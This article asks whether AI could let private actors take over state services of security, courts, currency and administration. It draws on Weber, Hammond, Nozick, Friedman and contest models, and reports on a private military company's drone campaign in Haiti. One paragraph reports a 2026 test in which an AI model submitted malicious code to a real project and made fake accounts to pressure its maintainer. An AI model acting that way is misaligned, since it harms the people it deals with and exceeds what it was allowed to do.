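# Could advanced AI let non-state actors supply security, courts, money and administration?

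## Which services states monopolize, and the claim that AI changes this

A modern state claims the final say over force, legal judgment, money and public administration within its borders. Non-state actors (companies, networks, armed groups and other bodies outside government) already do much of the daily work in all four areas, mostly under licence or contract. Since the 1990s, some writers have argued that computing will let non-state actors supply these services on their own authority, and in the 2020s the argument has focused on artificial intelligence (AI). Other writers expect AI to strengthen states, or to tie governments more closely to a few technology firms.

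### The monopoly, the services and three questions

*Politics as a Vocation*, by the German sociologist Max Weber (1919), gives the standard definition of what states claim. It defines a state as the community that, in a particular territory, "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force". People may still defend themselves and firms may post guards, but "only to the extent to which the state permits it". The claim must also succeed, so a government whose orders nobody follows in a border province has no monopoly there, even if it claims one.

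Weber's formula covers only force, but the same lecture describes how monarchs built the modern state by taking the means of warfare, administration and finance from people who had held them in their own right. The idea of a state monopoly therefore extends naturally to other services. A state monopolizes a service when it successfully claims that others may supply that service only with its permission.

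Four services are at issue. Security is the protection of people and property against violence, if necessary by violence. Adjudication is the binding settlement of disputes. Currency means issuing money and deciding what people may use to pay debts and taxes. For administration, this section uses a description from *Serving Citizens 2026* (2026), a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries: the processes through which people comply with laws, obtain government services and exercise their rights, such as registering a birth, getting a passport or applying for a permit. This section also counts tax collection as administration, although political scientists often list it separately. Carugati, Loyle and Steinberg, in *The Sensitive Politics Of Information For Digital States*, divide the state's core work into coercion, extraction and administration, and note that all three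 depend on information about citizens.

Three questions are useful for each service. Who delivers it, by patrolling, judging or keeping records? Who sets the rules, including who may receive the service and on what terms? And who ultimately enforces those rules when a person or organisation refuses to comply?

A private company can deliver a service while the state sets the rules and enforces them. A security company patrols a shopping centre, for example, but the law limits how much force its guards may use and, in many places, requires them to have a licence. If a thief fights back, the police deal with it. In commercial arbitration, two companies agree to accept the binding decision of a private judge. They choose the judge, the procedure and often the governing law, so they set many of the rules as well. But an arbitrator has no bailiffs, so if the loser won't pay, the winner goes to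 a state court, which can seize the loser's assets.

States have not always held even these monopolies. The English East India Company, chartered by the Crown in 1600 to trade, kept its own army, ran courts, struck coins and, from 1765, collected the taxes of Bengal. It could enforce its authority there with its own soldiers, but it remained subject to Parliament, which tightened its control from 1773. In 1858 the Crown took over the company's Indian territories. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, quote the political scientist Janice Thomson as observing that actual state control has varied enormously across periods, regions and issues, while the claim to ultimate authority has lasted more than three centuries. A mixture of public and private supply is therefore the historical norm, so finding one today is weak evidence that the state is declining.

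### From *The Sovereign Individual* to *AI and Leviathan*

The best-known early version of the claim is *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by James Dale Davidson, an American anti-tax campaigner, and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times*. They started from the costs and rewards of violence, and argued that microprocessors let smaller groups use or control force effectively, so large states lose their advantage. In their account, wealth also moves online, where it is hard to tax. Governments must then compete for rich and mobile people much as businesses compete for customers, and can no longer charge more for their services than those services are worth to the people paying.

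The two writers forecast from this that governments' capacity to tax would fall by 50 to 70 percent, that private "cybermoney" would replace state money, and that private providers would take over almost all government services. They also predicted that leagues of merchants, like the medieval Hanse, would protect their members and help enforce contracts.

The tax forecast is the easiest to check, and so far it has failed. The OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025) puts average tax revenue in member countries at 32.9 percent of GDP in 2000 and 34.1 percent in 2024, the highest average on record. The American figure fell from 28.3 to 25.6 percent, but it did not come close to halving. Tax revenue may have held up partly because online transactions leave records. Carugati and colleagues report that after Ethiopia began to digitize tax filing in 2010, income tax revenue rose by 12 percent and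 value-added tax revenue by 48 percent. They also cite an estimate that governments worldwide lose $500 billion to $600 billion a year to evasion, so the escape routes in the book do exist, but they have not produced the predicted fall in revenue. In an otherwise admiring review of the book, Kaza (1998) warned that computing could serve an authoritarian state as easily as it could free individuals.

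The economist Samuel Hammond argues for the claim on different grounds in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of newsletter essays republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. He starts from transaction costs (the costs of finding partners, bargaining, monitoring and enforcing agreements) rather than from violence, as Davidson and Rees-Mogg did.

The argument starts from the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist. A company does work in-house when outside contractors are hard to monitor. Hammond explains the scope of government in the same way. People who breathe a factory's smoke could negotiate a price with its owner, but organizing all of them would be so expensive that a pollution tax is simpler. If the costs of bargaining and monitoring change, the list of things worth doing through government changes too.

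Hammond argues that AI sharply lowers the costs of searching, negotiating and checking compliance, because software can do this work around the clock. An AI arbitrator could work through an enormous file of evidence in an afternoon. Private contracts then become practical for tasks that once needed a public agency, much as ride-hailing apps took over from city taxi regulation.

Cheaper monitoring helps governments as well as private bodies, so it does not by itself favour private ones. Hammond even cites evidence that better monitoring can enlarge the state. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso used the staggered spread of railways and telegraph lines between 1817 and 1905 to study the US federal bureaucracy, and found that it grew as politicians became better able to monitor distant officials. Hammond gives two reasons why AI should shrink the state instead. First, constitutional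 rights keep liberal governments from the most intrusive uses of AI. Prosecutors could not force a defendant to sit in front of a near-perfect lie detector, for example, while most private organisations face no such bar. Second, companies adopt AI much faster than public agencies do.

The third essay in the Foundation for American Innovation series also describes how AI could create more work than governments can handle. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and AI accountants make tax returns too convoluted for auditors. Slow governments then fragment or withdraw to a few core tasks, and private bodies take over the rest, including protection against the misuse of AI. Hammond calls this the "techno-feudalist" path. Examples include AI arbitration, neighbourhoods with their own drones and facial recognition, underwriters who replace government safety inspectors, and cities that reincorporate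 as company towns.

Hammond's essays present this outcome as the default if the US government barely adapts, but Hammond does not recommend it, arguing that a patchwork of small private jurisdictions would invite conquest and tend to merge back into states. In later statements, Hammond describes the same mechanism but attributes more of the gains to the state. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Hammond again discussed how collapsing transaction costs could push societies towards private alternatives to government functions. In another interview, the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, Hammond described AI as strengthening state and society at once. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) places free societies in a "narrow corridor" between an overbearing state and an absent one.

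The weak point is the claim that private bodies gain more than governments do. Some governments are slow to adopt AI, but they can change that, and Hammond's own proposals assume that they can. The constitutional point is stronger, but it explains only why private firms would do more of the surveillance, not why they would escape the law while doing it. Hammond's favourite example, airports, has the same gap. The third essay describes them as small opt-in surveillance states staffed largely by outside contractors, and argues that they show the advantages of handing security to private organisations. Yet governments write the screening rules, public bodies own most US airports (as Hammond notes), and the police deal with passengers who assault screeners. Airports are therefore evidence about the private delivery of security, but not for the forecast about who rules.

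### The scenario for 2024 to 2027

Hammond's scenario usefully includes dates. In the scenario, from 2024 to 2027, synthetic material makes up the vast majority of online content, and companies use language models to automate paperwork and regulatory compliance, with an economic effect like the downsizing wave of the late 1990s. Weakly agentic AIs leak onto the internet as intelligent malware. Countries rush to nationalize computing and telecommunications infrastructure, platforms restrict access to keep bots out, and science starts to accelerate.

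The scenario has a year left to run, and its record so far is mixed. It looks too cautious about science, at least in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Business has moved more slowly. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. The labour market also does not look much like that of the late 1990s. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) covered a study that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The study attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI only as a possible cause.

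The malware forecast has partly come true. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in a July 2026 test, a model from the AI company Anthropic submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm, and this was one model in one test, far short of a worm spreading across the internet. On nationalization, governments talk a great deal about "sovereign AI", and Srivastava and Bullock quote Indian and French officials doing so, but private companies still build the leading models.

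None of this tests the claim about state services, however, because the relevant parts of the scenario come later. The scenario places overwhelmed courts, collapsing tax audits and the flight to private arbitration in 2032 to 2035, neighbourhood drone patrols in 2036 to 2039, and company-town cities in the 2040s. A good score for 2024 to 2027 would show that Hammond understood the technology, but it would be much weaker evidence for Hammond's theory of the state.

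### Entanglement instead of replacement

Srivastava and Bullock, who work on international relations and public administration, hold the main rival position. They accept most of Hammond's observations about private power but reject the conclusion. Because they separate two meanings of sovereignty, they expect technology companies to cooperate with states and fight them at the same time, not to replace them.

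Sovereignty as an institution is the shared understanding among states that only states hold final political authority. Large technology firms are richer than most countries, yet none can join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty. Sovereignty as a practice is the performance of the functions that people expect of a sovereign. These functions change over time (rubbish collection was added only recently), and states often perform them with private help. During the Covid pandemic, health ministries ran contact tracing on Apple's and Google's operating systems. The European Union regulates American technology companies and also works with them to build its "sovereign cloud". On this view, a government that relies on a private supplier may gain capacity without giving up its claim to rule, and it is likely to assert that claim more loudly as it relies more on private AI.

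The entanglement account fits the present better than the account of state retreat, but it is hard to disprove. The essay offers a taxonomy with illustrative cases, and nearly any mixture of cooperation and conflict would count as entanglement. Exclusion from the United Nations is also weak evidence of who would win a confrontation on the ground.

In *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas argues that private actors take part in governing only when states let them, and that states can withdraw that permission. China's crackdown on its digital platforms in 2021 wiped out about a trillion dollars of their market value. In 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the administration objected to the limits the company had placed on the use of its AI. A Pentagon official told the press that Anthropic does not get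 to "make the rules". Both episodes show governments willing to hurt firms they also want to succeed. But punishing a supplier is easier than doing without one, and most of Daugirdas's other evidence concerns seats and influence in international organisations, where a state loses fairly little by excluding private actors.

### When outsourcing becomes loss

A government that hires guards, recognises arbitrators or licenses banks has outsourced delivery and perhaps some of the rule-setting. It keeps its monopoly as long as it can withdraw permission and enforce the withdrawal. It loses the monopoly when a supplier openly defies an order to stop or change its terms, and the people the supplier serves still treat its decisions as binding.

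For security, that would mean a company or militia that still patrols a district after an order to disarm. For courts, it would mean a private tribunal whose rulings people obey even when a court has annulled them. A private currency would qualify if so many shops and workers kept using it after a ban that the government had trouble collecting taxes in its own money. A private land register would qualify if buyers trusted it over the public one whenever the two disagreed. Scale and duration matter in every case, because all states have smugglers and unlicensed moneylenders, and Weber's definition requires the state's claim to be successful but not perfect.

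Dependence is harder to classify, because a government may keep every legal power to dismiss a supplier but have no replacement. After a shooting in San Bernardino, California, in 2015, the FBI wanted access to an attacker's iPhone and Apple refused. As Carugati and colleagues recount, the FBI failed to reach an agreement with Apple after a long legal battle and turned to an Australian security firm, which got into the phone. Without such a firm, Apple's refusal might have stood, at least until a judge or Congress overrode it, even though the law would have been the same. Telling outsourcing from loss in such cases requires knowing how long a replacement would take, who holds the data and equipment in the meantime, and what happened the last time the government overruled the supplier.

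## Why protection and law tend to end up with one supplier

Several philosophers and economists have argued that if private firms sold protection with no state above them, competition would not last, because the firms would fight, merge or collude until each area had one final enforcer. Anyone who forecasts that AI will bring many competing suppliers of security and law has to answer this argument, which is much older than the technology.

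### Nozick's dominant agency

The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick was answering anarchists who hold that every state violates people's rights. He argued that a state could arise from private dealings without anyone planning it or violating anyone's rights. In his story, people without a government first band together to defend one another. They tire of turning out for every neighbour's quarrel, so entrepreneurs start to sell protection. Their agencies catch thieves, judge disputes and enforce the verdicts.

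Nozick considers three possibilities when the clients of two protection agencies quarrel and the agencies reach different verdicts. If one agency regularly wins the resulting fights, the loser's clients switch to it. If each agency wins close to its own base, clients move or switch agencies, and a border forms between the two territories. If the two are evenly matched, they tire of costly battles and agree to obey a third-party judge. They remain separate agencies but belong to one legal system with one final court. In every case, nearly everyone in a given area ends up under a single system of enforcement. An introduction to Nozick from Essential Scholars (2023) adds that agencies that always agreed would probably merge too, for efficiency.

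Protection tends to end up with one supplier because an agency's protection loses much of its value once a client's opponent hires a stronger agency, so customers move to the strongest. Most goods don't work this way. A loaf of bread, for example, is no worse because a rival baker makes a better one.

Nozick's dominant agency is not quite a state, since a few people might still refuse to join and might punish its clients by their own methods. Nozick argues that the agency may forbid methods it considers unreliable, but is then morally obliged to compensate these people by protecting them too, which makes it a minimal state. A real agency might forbid the methods without compensating anyone, but it would still be the only supplier.

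In an essay on the Mises Institute's site, the economist Murray Rothbard objected that Nozick's agencies fight too readily. Nozick had assumed that the agencies act in good faith, but Rothbard argued that at least one side in any battle must be an aggressor, and that battles are expensive and drive clients away.

### Friedman's contracts and Cowen's cartel

The economist David Friedman (1995), in *The Machinery of Freedom*, explains why rival protection agencies might go to arbitration rather than fight. In his example, a burglar steals a television from a client of one agency, Tannahelp. Camera footage points to Joe Bock, who denies the theft and is a client of a rival agency, Dawn Defense. Tannahelp could send six men to collect the television, and Dawn could send eight to stop them. But someone might get hurt, the employees would want higher wages for the risk, both agencies would have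 to raise their prices, and a third firm would take their customers. So they go to an arbitrator. If the arbitrator finds Joe guilty, Dawn lets Tannahelp collect the television. If not, Tannahelp pays Joe and Dawn for their trouble.

Each pair of established agencies would choose a court before any dispute arose, and the choice of court would also settle the law. Agencies would therefore buy and sell legal rules on behalf of their customers, which Friedman illustrates with the death penalty. One agency could earn an extra $20,000 a year by guaranteeing its customers a court that imposes it, and the other could earn an extra $40,000 by guaranteeing a court that does not. The second agency pays $30,000 to the first to accept a court without the death penalty. The second then raises its charges by $35,000 in total, the first cuts its charges by $25,000, and each gains $5,000.

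Friedman argues that the strongest agency would not take over the others, because its customers can leave. People don't want a protector that fights near their homes, and an agency without clients can't pay its troops. Stolen goods are also worth less to the thief than to the victim, so victims would outspend thieves on protection and an agency for criminals would fail.

Friedman worries more that the agencies might join together and become a government. He thinks this might be practical if the United States had only two or three agencies, but if it had 10,000, customers could hire another agency to protect them from the plotters. He guesses that the number would be nearer 10,000 than three, because police forces serving a million people already seem far too large to be efficient. But police performance is evidence about the best size for patrolling and answering calls, and only weak evidence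 about the best size for beating another armed organisation.

In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, the economist Tyler Cowen accepts that protection agencies could cooperate but argues that this cooperation is itself the danger. Shoppers can use a supermarket that is in a price war with its rivals, but nobody wants an agency whose decisions other agencies ignore. A new agency therefore needs the cooperation of existing ones before it can win customers.

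An agency might attract business by promising never to hand over a guilty client. Friedman expects the market to drive such an agency out of business. Cowen thinks customers might like the promise, and that the agency would fail only because other agencies attacked it or refused to deal with it. They could do the same to an honest agency that merely charged less than the agreed price. The network of agencies could divide the country into exclusive territories and start collecting taxes. New entrants and cheating members usually break up a cartel, but here neither could offer customers a verdict that anyone else would respect.

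Cowen concludes that Friedman's position is inconsistent, because agencies too numerous to run a cartel would also be too numerous to punish outlaws together. The number of agencies is also the wrong measure of whether they can collude. Existing countries have many police forces and local governments, which act together because there are few sources of final judgment above them. If small agencies could collude only locally, they would form a small government instead of a large one.

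Caplan and Stringham (2003) reply in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* that Cowen conflates cooperation that enforces itself with cooperation that does not. If two agencies both save money by arbitrating, neither has much reason to stop. In a price cartel, each member gains by quietly undercutting the others, so the cartel needs someone to catch and punish cheats. Agencies might therefore manage to arbitrate but fail to fix prices. This argument works well for two agencies of similar strength that expect to meet again, but less well for outlaws, because suppressing them costs money and every agency would prefer that another one paid.

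In *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson agreed with Friedman that outlaw agencies would probably lose customers even without much coordination against them. But he thought the risk of collusion was serious enough to propose antitrust regulation of private law. A regulator must be stronger than an armed agency to break it up against its will, so Hanson's proposal still keeps an enforcer of last resort above the market.

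### How much does the stronger side win?

The dispute between Nozick and Friedman depends partly on how much a stronger agency would gain by fighting. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, studied that question for any setting in which the parties can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Hirshleifer gives examples as different as rival states, the gangs of Prohibition-era Chicago, and gold-rush miners facing claim jumpers. Each party divides its resources between production and fighting, and a contest function turns fighting effort into shares of whatever the parties are fighting over. For two sides:

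Side 1's share = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

F₁ and F₂ are the two sides' fighting efforts, and m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly an advantage in fighting resources turns into victory. Suppose side 1 puts in twice as much effort as side 2. If m is 0.5, the ratio of their shares is about 1.41 to 1, so side 1 gets 59 percent. If m is 1, the ratio is 2 to 1 and side 1 gets 67 percent. If m is 4, it is 16 to 1 and side 1 gets 94 percent. Decisiveness is low in a war where walls and mountains let the weaker side hold on to a good deal, and high in an open battle that destroys the smaller army.

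Hirshleifer finds that several armed parties can coexist only if decisiveness (m) is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and every party's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise anarchy gives way to a more organised system, such as a hierarchy, or to what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, in which nobody holds territory, as with fish that feed on the move in the open sea. According to Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, anarchy in Hirshleifer's model breaks down when m is above one.

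A simplified calculation shows why values above one are dangerous. Let the sides fight repeatedly, and let each put the same fraction of its current holdings into the next fight. The winner of one round then has more to spend in the next. Starting from a two-to-one advantage, the stronger side's share develops like this:

| Decisiveness (m) | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
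| 0.5 | 59% | 54% | 52% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Below one, the initial advantage fades and the two sides approach equality. Above one, it feeds on itself until one side has nearly everything.

The survival condition limits the number of agencies even when decisiveness is low. If the contested income is 100 and each agency needs 10 to keep going, at most ten can survive, and fewer once they pay for weapons.

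Other assumptions can change the result. Hirshleifer treats each side as a single actor. Hausken models each side as individuals who are tempted to leave the fighting to their comrades, and finds that rival groups can then coexist even when m is well above one, though high decisiveness makes the balance easier to upset. Hirshleifer also pointed out, in an earlier note on contests, that success may depend on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio, so that 100 fighters against 90 would fare as well as 1,000 against 990.

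### When rulers compete for subjects

Hirshleifer's contenders fight over resources. *The market for protection and the origin of the state* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2010) adds producers of those resources and rulers who protect them for profit. *Proprietary Public Finance* (Skaperdas, 2011) gives a version with round numbers.

In a model without rulers, everyone chooses to be a producer or a bandit. A producer who spends a fraction x of the day on self-defence works for the remaining 1 − x and keeps a share x of the output, which leaves x(1 − x). Producers do best by spending half the day on each, which leaves them with 1/4 of what a full day's undisturbed work would yield. People change occupation until bandits also earn 1/4, which happens when half the population are bandits. Total output is then a quarter of its potential.

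Next, a single ruler hires guards. In the new equilibrium a fifth of the population are guards, the rest are producers, and there are no bandits. Output rises from 25 to 40 percent of its potential, but the ruler takes the whole gain as tribute, and everyone else still gets 0.25. A ruler who is better than bandits at seizing output can leave people worse off than if they had no ruler. In Skaperdas's example, producers then spend two thirds of their time protecting what they have and end up with about 0.15 (4/27).

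Such profits attract rivals. In an ordinary market, newcomers would offer lower prices, but peasants have little reason to trust a promise of lower tribute from a lord who has the power to take more. In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, lords instead hire warriors and fight over land and the peasants tied to it. New lords keep entering until being a lord pays hardly better than farming. By then, warriors, guards and the lords' own retinues have used up almost everything society gained by suppressing banditry, and output has fallen back close to its level under anarchy.

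Self-governing villages do better than this as long as no lords are nearby. But each villager gains by leaving guard duty to the others, and the temptation is stronger in a large group, so villages stay small. In Konrad and Skaperdas's worked example, defence against neighbouring lords takes so much of a small village's resources that its members would be better off as a lord's subjects.

The usual outcome in this model is several lords, each with a monopoly over a different group of peasants. Nozick also allowed for borders between agencies, and in both cases a person who needs protection has only one supplier available. Friedman reaches a different result mostly because he assumes that clients can change protector without moving house, while Konrad and Skaperdas assume that peasants can't leave at all. Konrad and Skaperdas accept that governments today also compete for mobile people, and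 consider their model most relevant to the long period before modern democracy and to places where the state is weak. More competition is easier to imagine for online services than for the defence of a street, because people with savings online are closer to the position of Friedman's clients, and people with homes, shops or farmland are closer to that of the peasants.

### Why the services support each other

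Skaperdas points out that a client can safely hire guards from a security firm such as Brink's because the client can sue the firm and the state can jail its employees. Without courts, little except social norms would stop the guards from demanding more than the robbers did. This safeguard is already weak where courts are weak, as in Haiti, whose government has hired a foreign security company to fight gangs.

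A court, in turn, needs people who can seize a loser's property, and those people want wages. Paying them takes regular revenue, and collecting revenue requires records of who owns what and who has paid. *Statehood Without Capacity* (Spruk, 2026) represents this dependence by treating a state's effectiveness as a function of four inputs: control over force, fiscal capacity, administrative capability and legal credibility. A rise in any input makes the state more effective. The function is also supermodular, which means that improving one input never reduces the benefit of improving another, and may increase it.

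A simple function of this kind multiplies the capacities together, each scored from 0 to 1. If the other three capacities score 1, raising the courts' score from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.5 to the product. If the other three score 0.5, the same reform adds only about 0.06. A company that used AI to build excellent courts but had no force or revenue of its own would gain that little or less, unless it could use a state's.

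Spruk assumes this relationship and does not estimate it from data. The mathematical condition is also mild, since it holds even if the four capacities have no effect on one another. The East India Company, which combined all four, fits the stronger reading that the capacities reinforce one another. Commercial arbitrators, however, do well with only one service by relying on the state to enforce their decisions.

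Even when services complement each other, one body may not end up supplying all of them. In Spruk's model, two elite factions unify only if both agree. Faction leaders may earn more from their own armed followers and patronage than from a share in a stronger common government, and foreign aid can reduce the harm from division enough to keep it going. Spruk applies the model to Palestine, where outside recognition has grown faster than the capacity to govern. Fragmented authority can therefore last a long time, but in this account it brings low investment, corruption and greater vulnerability to conflict.

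### Which quantities could AI change?

Skaperdas notes that changes in the technology of fighting have helped create new types of state before, so the theory allows for a large effect from AI. The effect would depend on which quantity AI changes, and for whom.

Drones and software can do some of the work of guards and soldiers, which may make force cheaper. But the contest function depends only on the ratio between the two sides' efforts, so if both get twice as much force for their money, their shares don't change. If only one side does and the budgets are equal, that side fields twice as much force as the other and takes 59, 67 or 94 percent in the three cases above. This suggests that there would be fewer suppliers if one agency got cheaper force before the others.

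Cheaper force does not make room for more agencies, even when all of them can buy it. Suppose n identical agencies compete for revenue of 100 a year. The contest function determines their shares, and each agency chooses the amount of force that maximizes its profit. If m, the decisiveness of force, is at most 1, each agency spends 100 × m(n − 1)/n² on force, whatever a drone costs. If the price of drones halves, every agency buys twice as many and earns the same profit as before. When m is 1, that profit is 100/n² before fixed costs such as a headquarters and a records system. Five agencies can then break even if each has fixed costs of 4 a year, and ten can if fixed costs fall to 1. If fixed costs stay at 4 but m falls to 0.5, thirteen can break even.

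Cheap machines could also weaken the reasons for peace in Friedman's story. Tannahelp and Dawn arbitrate partly because their employees would demand danger money to fight, which the agencies would not have to pay if they used drones. Friedman also argues that the conscience of the men with guns is the main thing preventing a military coup. If an agency's weapons obey one owner, fewer people are in a position to refuse, so this check is weaker unless the developer has built refusals into the software.

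AI could raise or lower decisiveness. If cheap drones let a weak group make every street dangerous to enter, doubling the attacker's budget helps it less, and m falls. If better surveillance and targeting let the stronger side destroy most of its opponent's equipment in the first hour, m rises. Weapons that favour defenders do not necessarily lower m, because a defender's advantage multiplies the effect of the defender's effort without changing the exponent m. In Konrad and Skaperdas's example, where m is at most 1, a higher m makes each lord hire more warriors and earn less. People become lords only while it pays, so this implies fewer lords. The owner of a thousand drones also does not have to persuade a thousand people to fight, so automation might remove the restraint that Hausken identified.

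Hammond's forecast of private government relies on cheaper monitoring. This would help Friedman's agencies check that they are all keeping their contracts with one another, which might number in the thousands. But it would also help Cowen's cartel. Cartels often fall apart because members secretly cut prices, and software that tracks every agency's prices and clients would expose those cuts. Caplan and Stringham's distinction between agreements that enforce themselves and those that do not would then matter less, because the second kind would become cheaper to police. Multiple suppliers seem most likely in commercial disputes, where firms that trade repeatedly may obey a private ruling just to keep their trading partners.

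The best argument for many suppliers rests on minimum efficient size, the smallest scale at which an agency can serve its clients at the lowest cost. Software could let a few dozen people run patrols, billing and records that once needed a large staff, and lower fixed costs make room for more agencies. But more agencies would not necessarily make clients better off. If they compete as Konrad and Skaperdas's lords do, the new agencies spend the savings on fighting one another.

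AI can also raise the efficient size of an agency. An agency that builds its own sensor networks and trains its own capable models spends a great deal before it serves its first client, and cameras that cover a whole city trace a stolen car more easily than cameras on a few streets. A small agency can avoid much of this expense by renting the system from a larger company. Many agencies might then operate, but the company that supplies their software could put any of them out of business by cutting off access.

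## Private military companies, guards and drones

Most private security workers are guards. Private military companies, which sell combat, training, guarding or military support, are a much smaller business, and governments are among their main customers. Cheap drones now let such a company kill many people with a small staff. A firm with about 200 people in Haiti has supported drone attacks that killed more than a thousand people there, but it still needs police and soldiers to hold the districts that gangs abandon.

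### Guards and their legal powers

Security guards outnumber police in many countries. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.2 million security guards in 2023, against roughly 650,000 police and sheriff's patrol officers. South Africa has more than half a million active registered guards, while its national police service employs fewer than 200,000 people. These headcounts overstate guards' share of the capacity to use force, because many guards are unarmed and spend their shifts watching doors and camera feeds.

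In England and Wales, guards have few special powers. Like anyone else, they may arrest a person they catch committing a serious offence if no police officer can do it in time, and they may use reasonable force. They may also remove trespassers on behalf of the property's owner. In South Carolina, a licensed guard has a sheriff's power of arrest, but only on the property the guard protects. The legislature granted this power by statute and could take it away.

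AI will probably change how many guards a site needs before it changes what guards are legally allowed to do. Software that monitors a hundred cameras can replace people who watch screens, but someone still has to confront intruders. A firm that uses such software to protect a whole district provides more of the district's security than before, but it gains no right to overrule the police.

### The parts of an armed force

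A force fighting for control of a district needs recruits, weapons, intelligence, command, a source of pay and enough people to hold the ground it captures. Drones and AI replace some of these much better than others.

Drones help private military companies most with weapons and recruits. A small quadcopter with explosives costs a few hundred dollars and can fly through a chosen window. The pilot stays out of rifle range, so a company can attack without finding men willing to storm a barricade. It needs fewer but more skilled people, including technicians who can handle explosives. Three Salvadoran soldiers in Haiti died while handling their own explosive drone, according to the Italian newspaper Il Post's report from Port-au-Prince, *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026).

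Drones supply pictures for intelligence, and software can search those pictures for a vehicle or a face, but neither reveals why someone is standing next to a gang leader. Informers still matter. The UN's *Interim report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2026) describes how gangs' contacts in the police and government often warn gang leaders before an operation.

Software can handle some command tasks, such as assigning drones to targets and tracking dozens of drones at once. Someone still has to decide who counts as a target and stop the unit from working for itself or for a higher bidder. AI can reduce the wage bill, but the unit still needs a source of funding.

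Holding ground is the hardest part to automate. Whoever holds a district has to search houses, arrest people, staff the police station and stay there. A drone can watch a street or kill someone in it, but it can't take anyone into custody. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual suggested at least 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents, or about 60,000 for the roughly three million people of greater Port-au-Prince. The rule is crude, and better surveillance may lower the number. But Haiti has fewer than one police officer per 1,000 residents, according to the police chief's figure in the Miami Herald's *Drones, heavy guns and fragile gains*.

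### Vectus Global in Haiti

Haiti's gangs grew much stronger after the assassination of President Jovenel Moïse in 2021, and by 2025 they controlled about 90 percent of the capital. A UN-backed police mission led by Kenya was meant to have 2,500 personnel, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that it had only 991. Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé turned to Vectus Global, a company led by Erik Prince, the founder of Blackwater. Blackwater guards killed Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square in 2007. Vectus works alongside Haitian police and army officers in a unit called the Task Force.

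*Haitian PM slammed for signing millions in foreign contracts that ‘undermine sovereignty’* (Blaise, 2026) gives the terms of the security contract as published by Fondasyon Je Klere, a Haitian human rights group. The contract began in March 2025 and cost $52 million, of which Haiti paid about $35.5 million in the first eight months. The formal contractor was Windward Wyoming, a company reportedly linked to Prince. The contract was due to end in March 2026, but Vectus was still fighting in Haiti in December.

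Estimates of the company's strength range from 129 people to nearly 200. The Miami Herald counted 129 in January 2026. bne IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* gives nearly 200, as does Il Post for December. With 200 people, the contract comes to $260,000 per person for the year, though part of that presumably paid for equipment. The gangs' labour is much cheaper. The police chief, André Jonas Vladimir Paraison, said that the gangs pay some attackers as little as $1.15 a day, and that "If 20 die today, we know that 100 will be ready tomorrow".

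Human pilots fly the Task Force's explosive drones, wearing goggles that show each drone's camera view until it explodes. The campaign is therefore evidence about cheap precision weapons, and only indirect evidence of what autonomous weapons might add.

The drones have helped the police survive. In the months before operations intensified in late 2025, police lost 25 armoured vehicles to ambushes with barricades, trenches and petrol bombs. Officials told the Miami Herald that vehicle losses then fell to zero. The Task Force also brought in heavy machine guns, so the drop can't be credited to drones alone.

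### How Human Rights Watch counted the dead

Human Rights Watch counted 141 drone operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. They killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738, according to its figures as reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61*. The dead included 43 adults who were reportedly not members of criminal groups, and 17 children.

Human Rights Watch (2026) compiled reports of attacks from organisations operating in Haiti. According to Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians*, the researchers also used videos of the strikes and interviews with doctors, victims' relatives and community leaders. Its death toll is a minimum because it leaves out deaths that nobody reported.

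The split between gang members and others is less certain than the total. Subtracting the 60 civilians leaves 1,183 dead, but some of them may not have belonged to gangs. Gang leaders often stop residents from leaving, and it is hard to tell who is a fighter in a crowded street. The UN's count for March to December 2025 shows a similar pattern, with 973 killed, including 39 residents outside the gangs. The two counts may share some sources, so they may not be fully independent. Neither shows which drones Vectus employees flew and which Haitian police flew.

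Il Post's figure of almost nine deaths per drone, compared with usually one in Ukraine, is probably much too high. It divides the deaths by the number of operations, but an operation can involve more than one drone. *Inside Erik Prince’s secretive operation taking on Haiti’s gangs* (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026) reports more than 2,000 strikes over about a year and a half. Even allowing for this period being longer than the one Il Post covers, that suggests many operations used several drones.

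Some attacks killed bystanders. On 20 September 2025, a drone exploded outside a recreation complex where a gang leader was handing out presents to children. Common Dreams reports that Human Rights Watch found the explosion killed nine children and one other person who did not belong to a gang.

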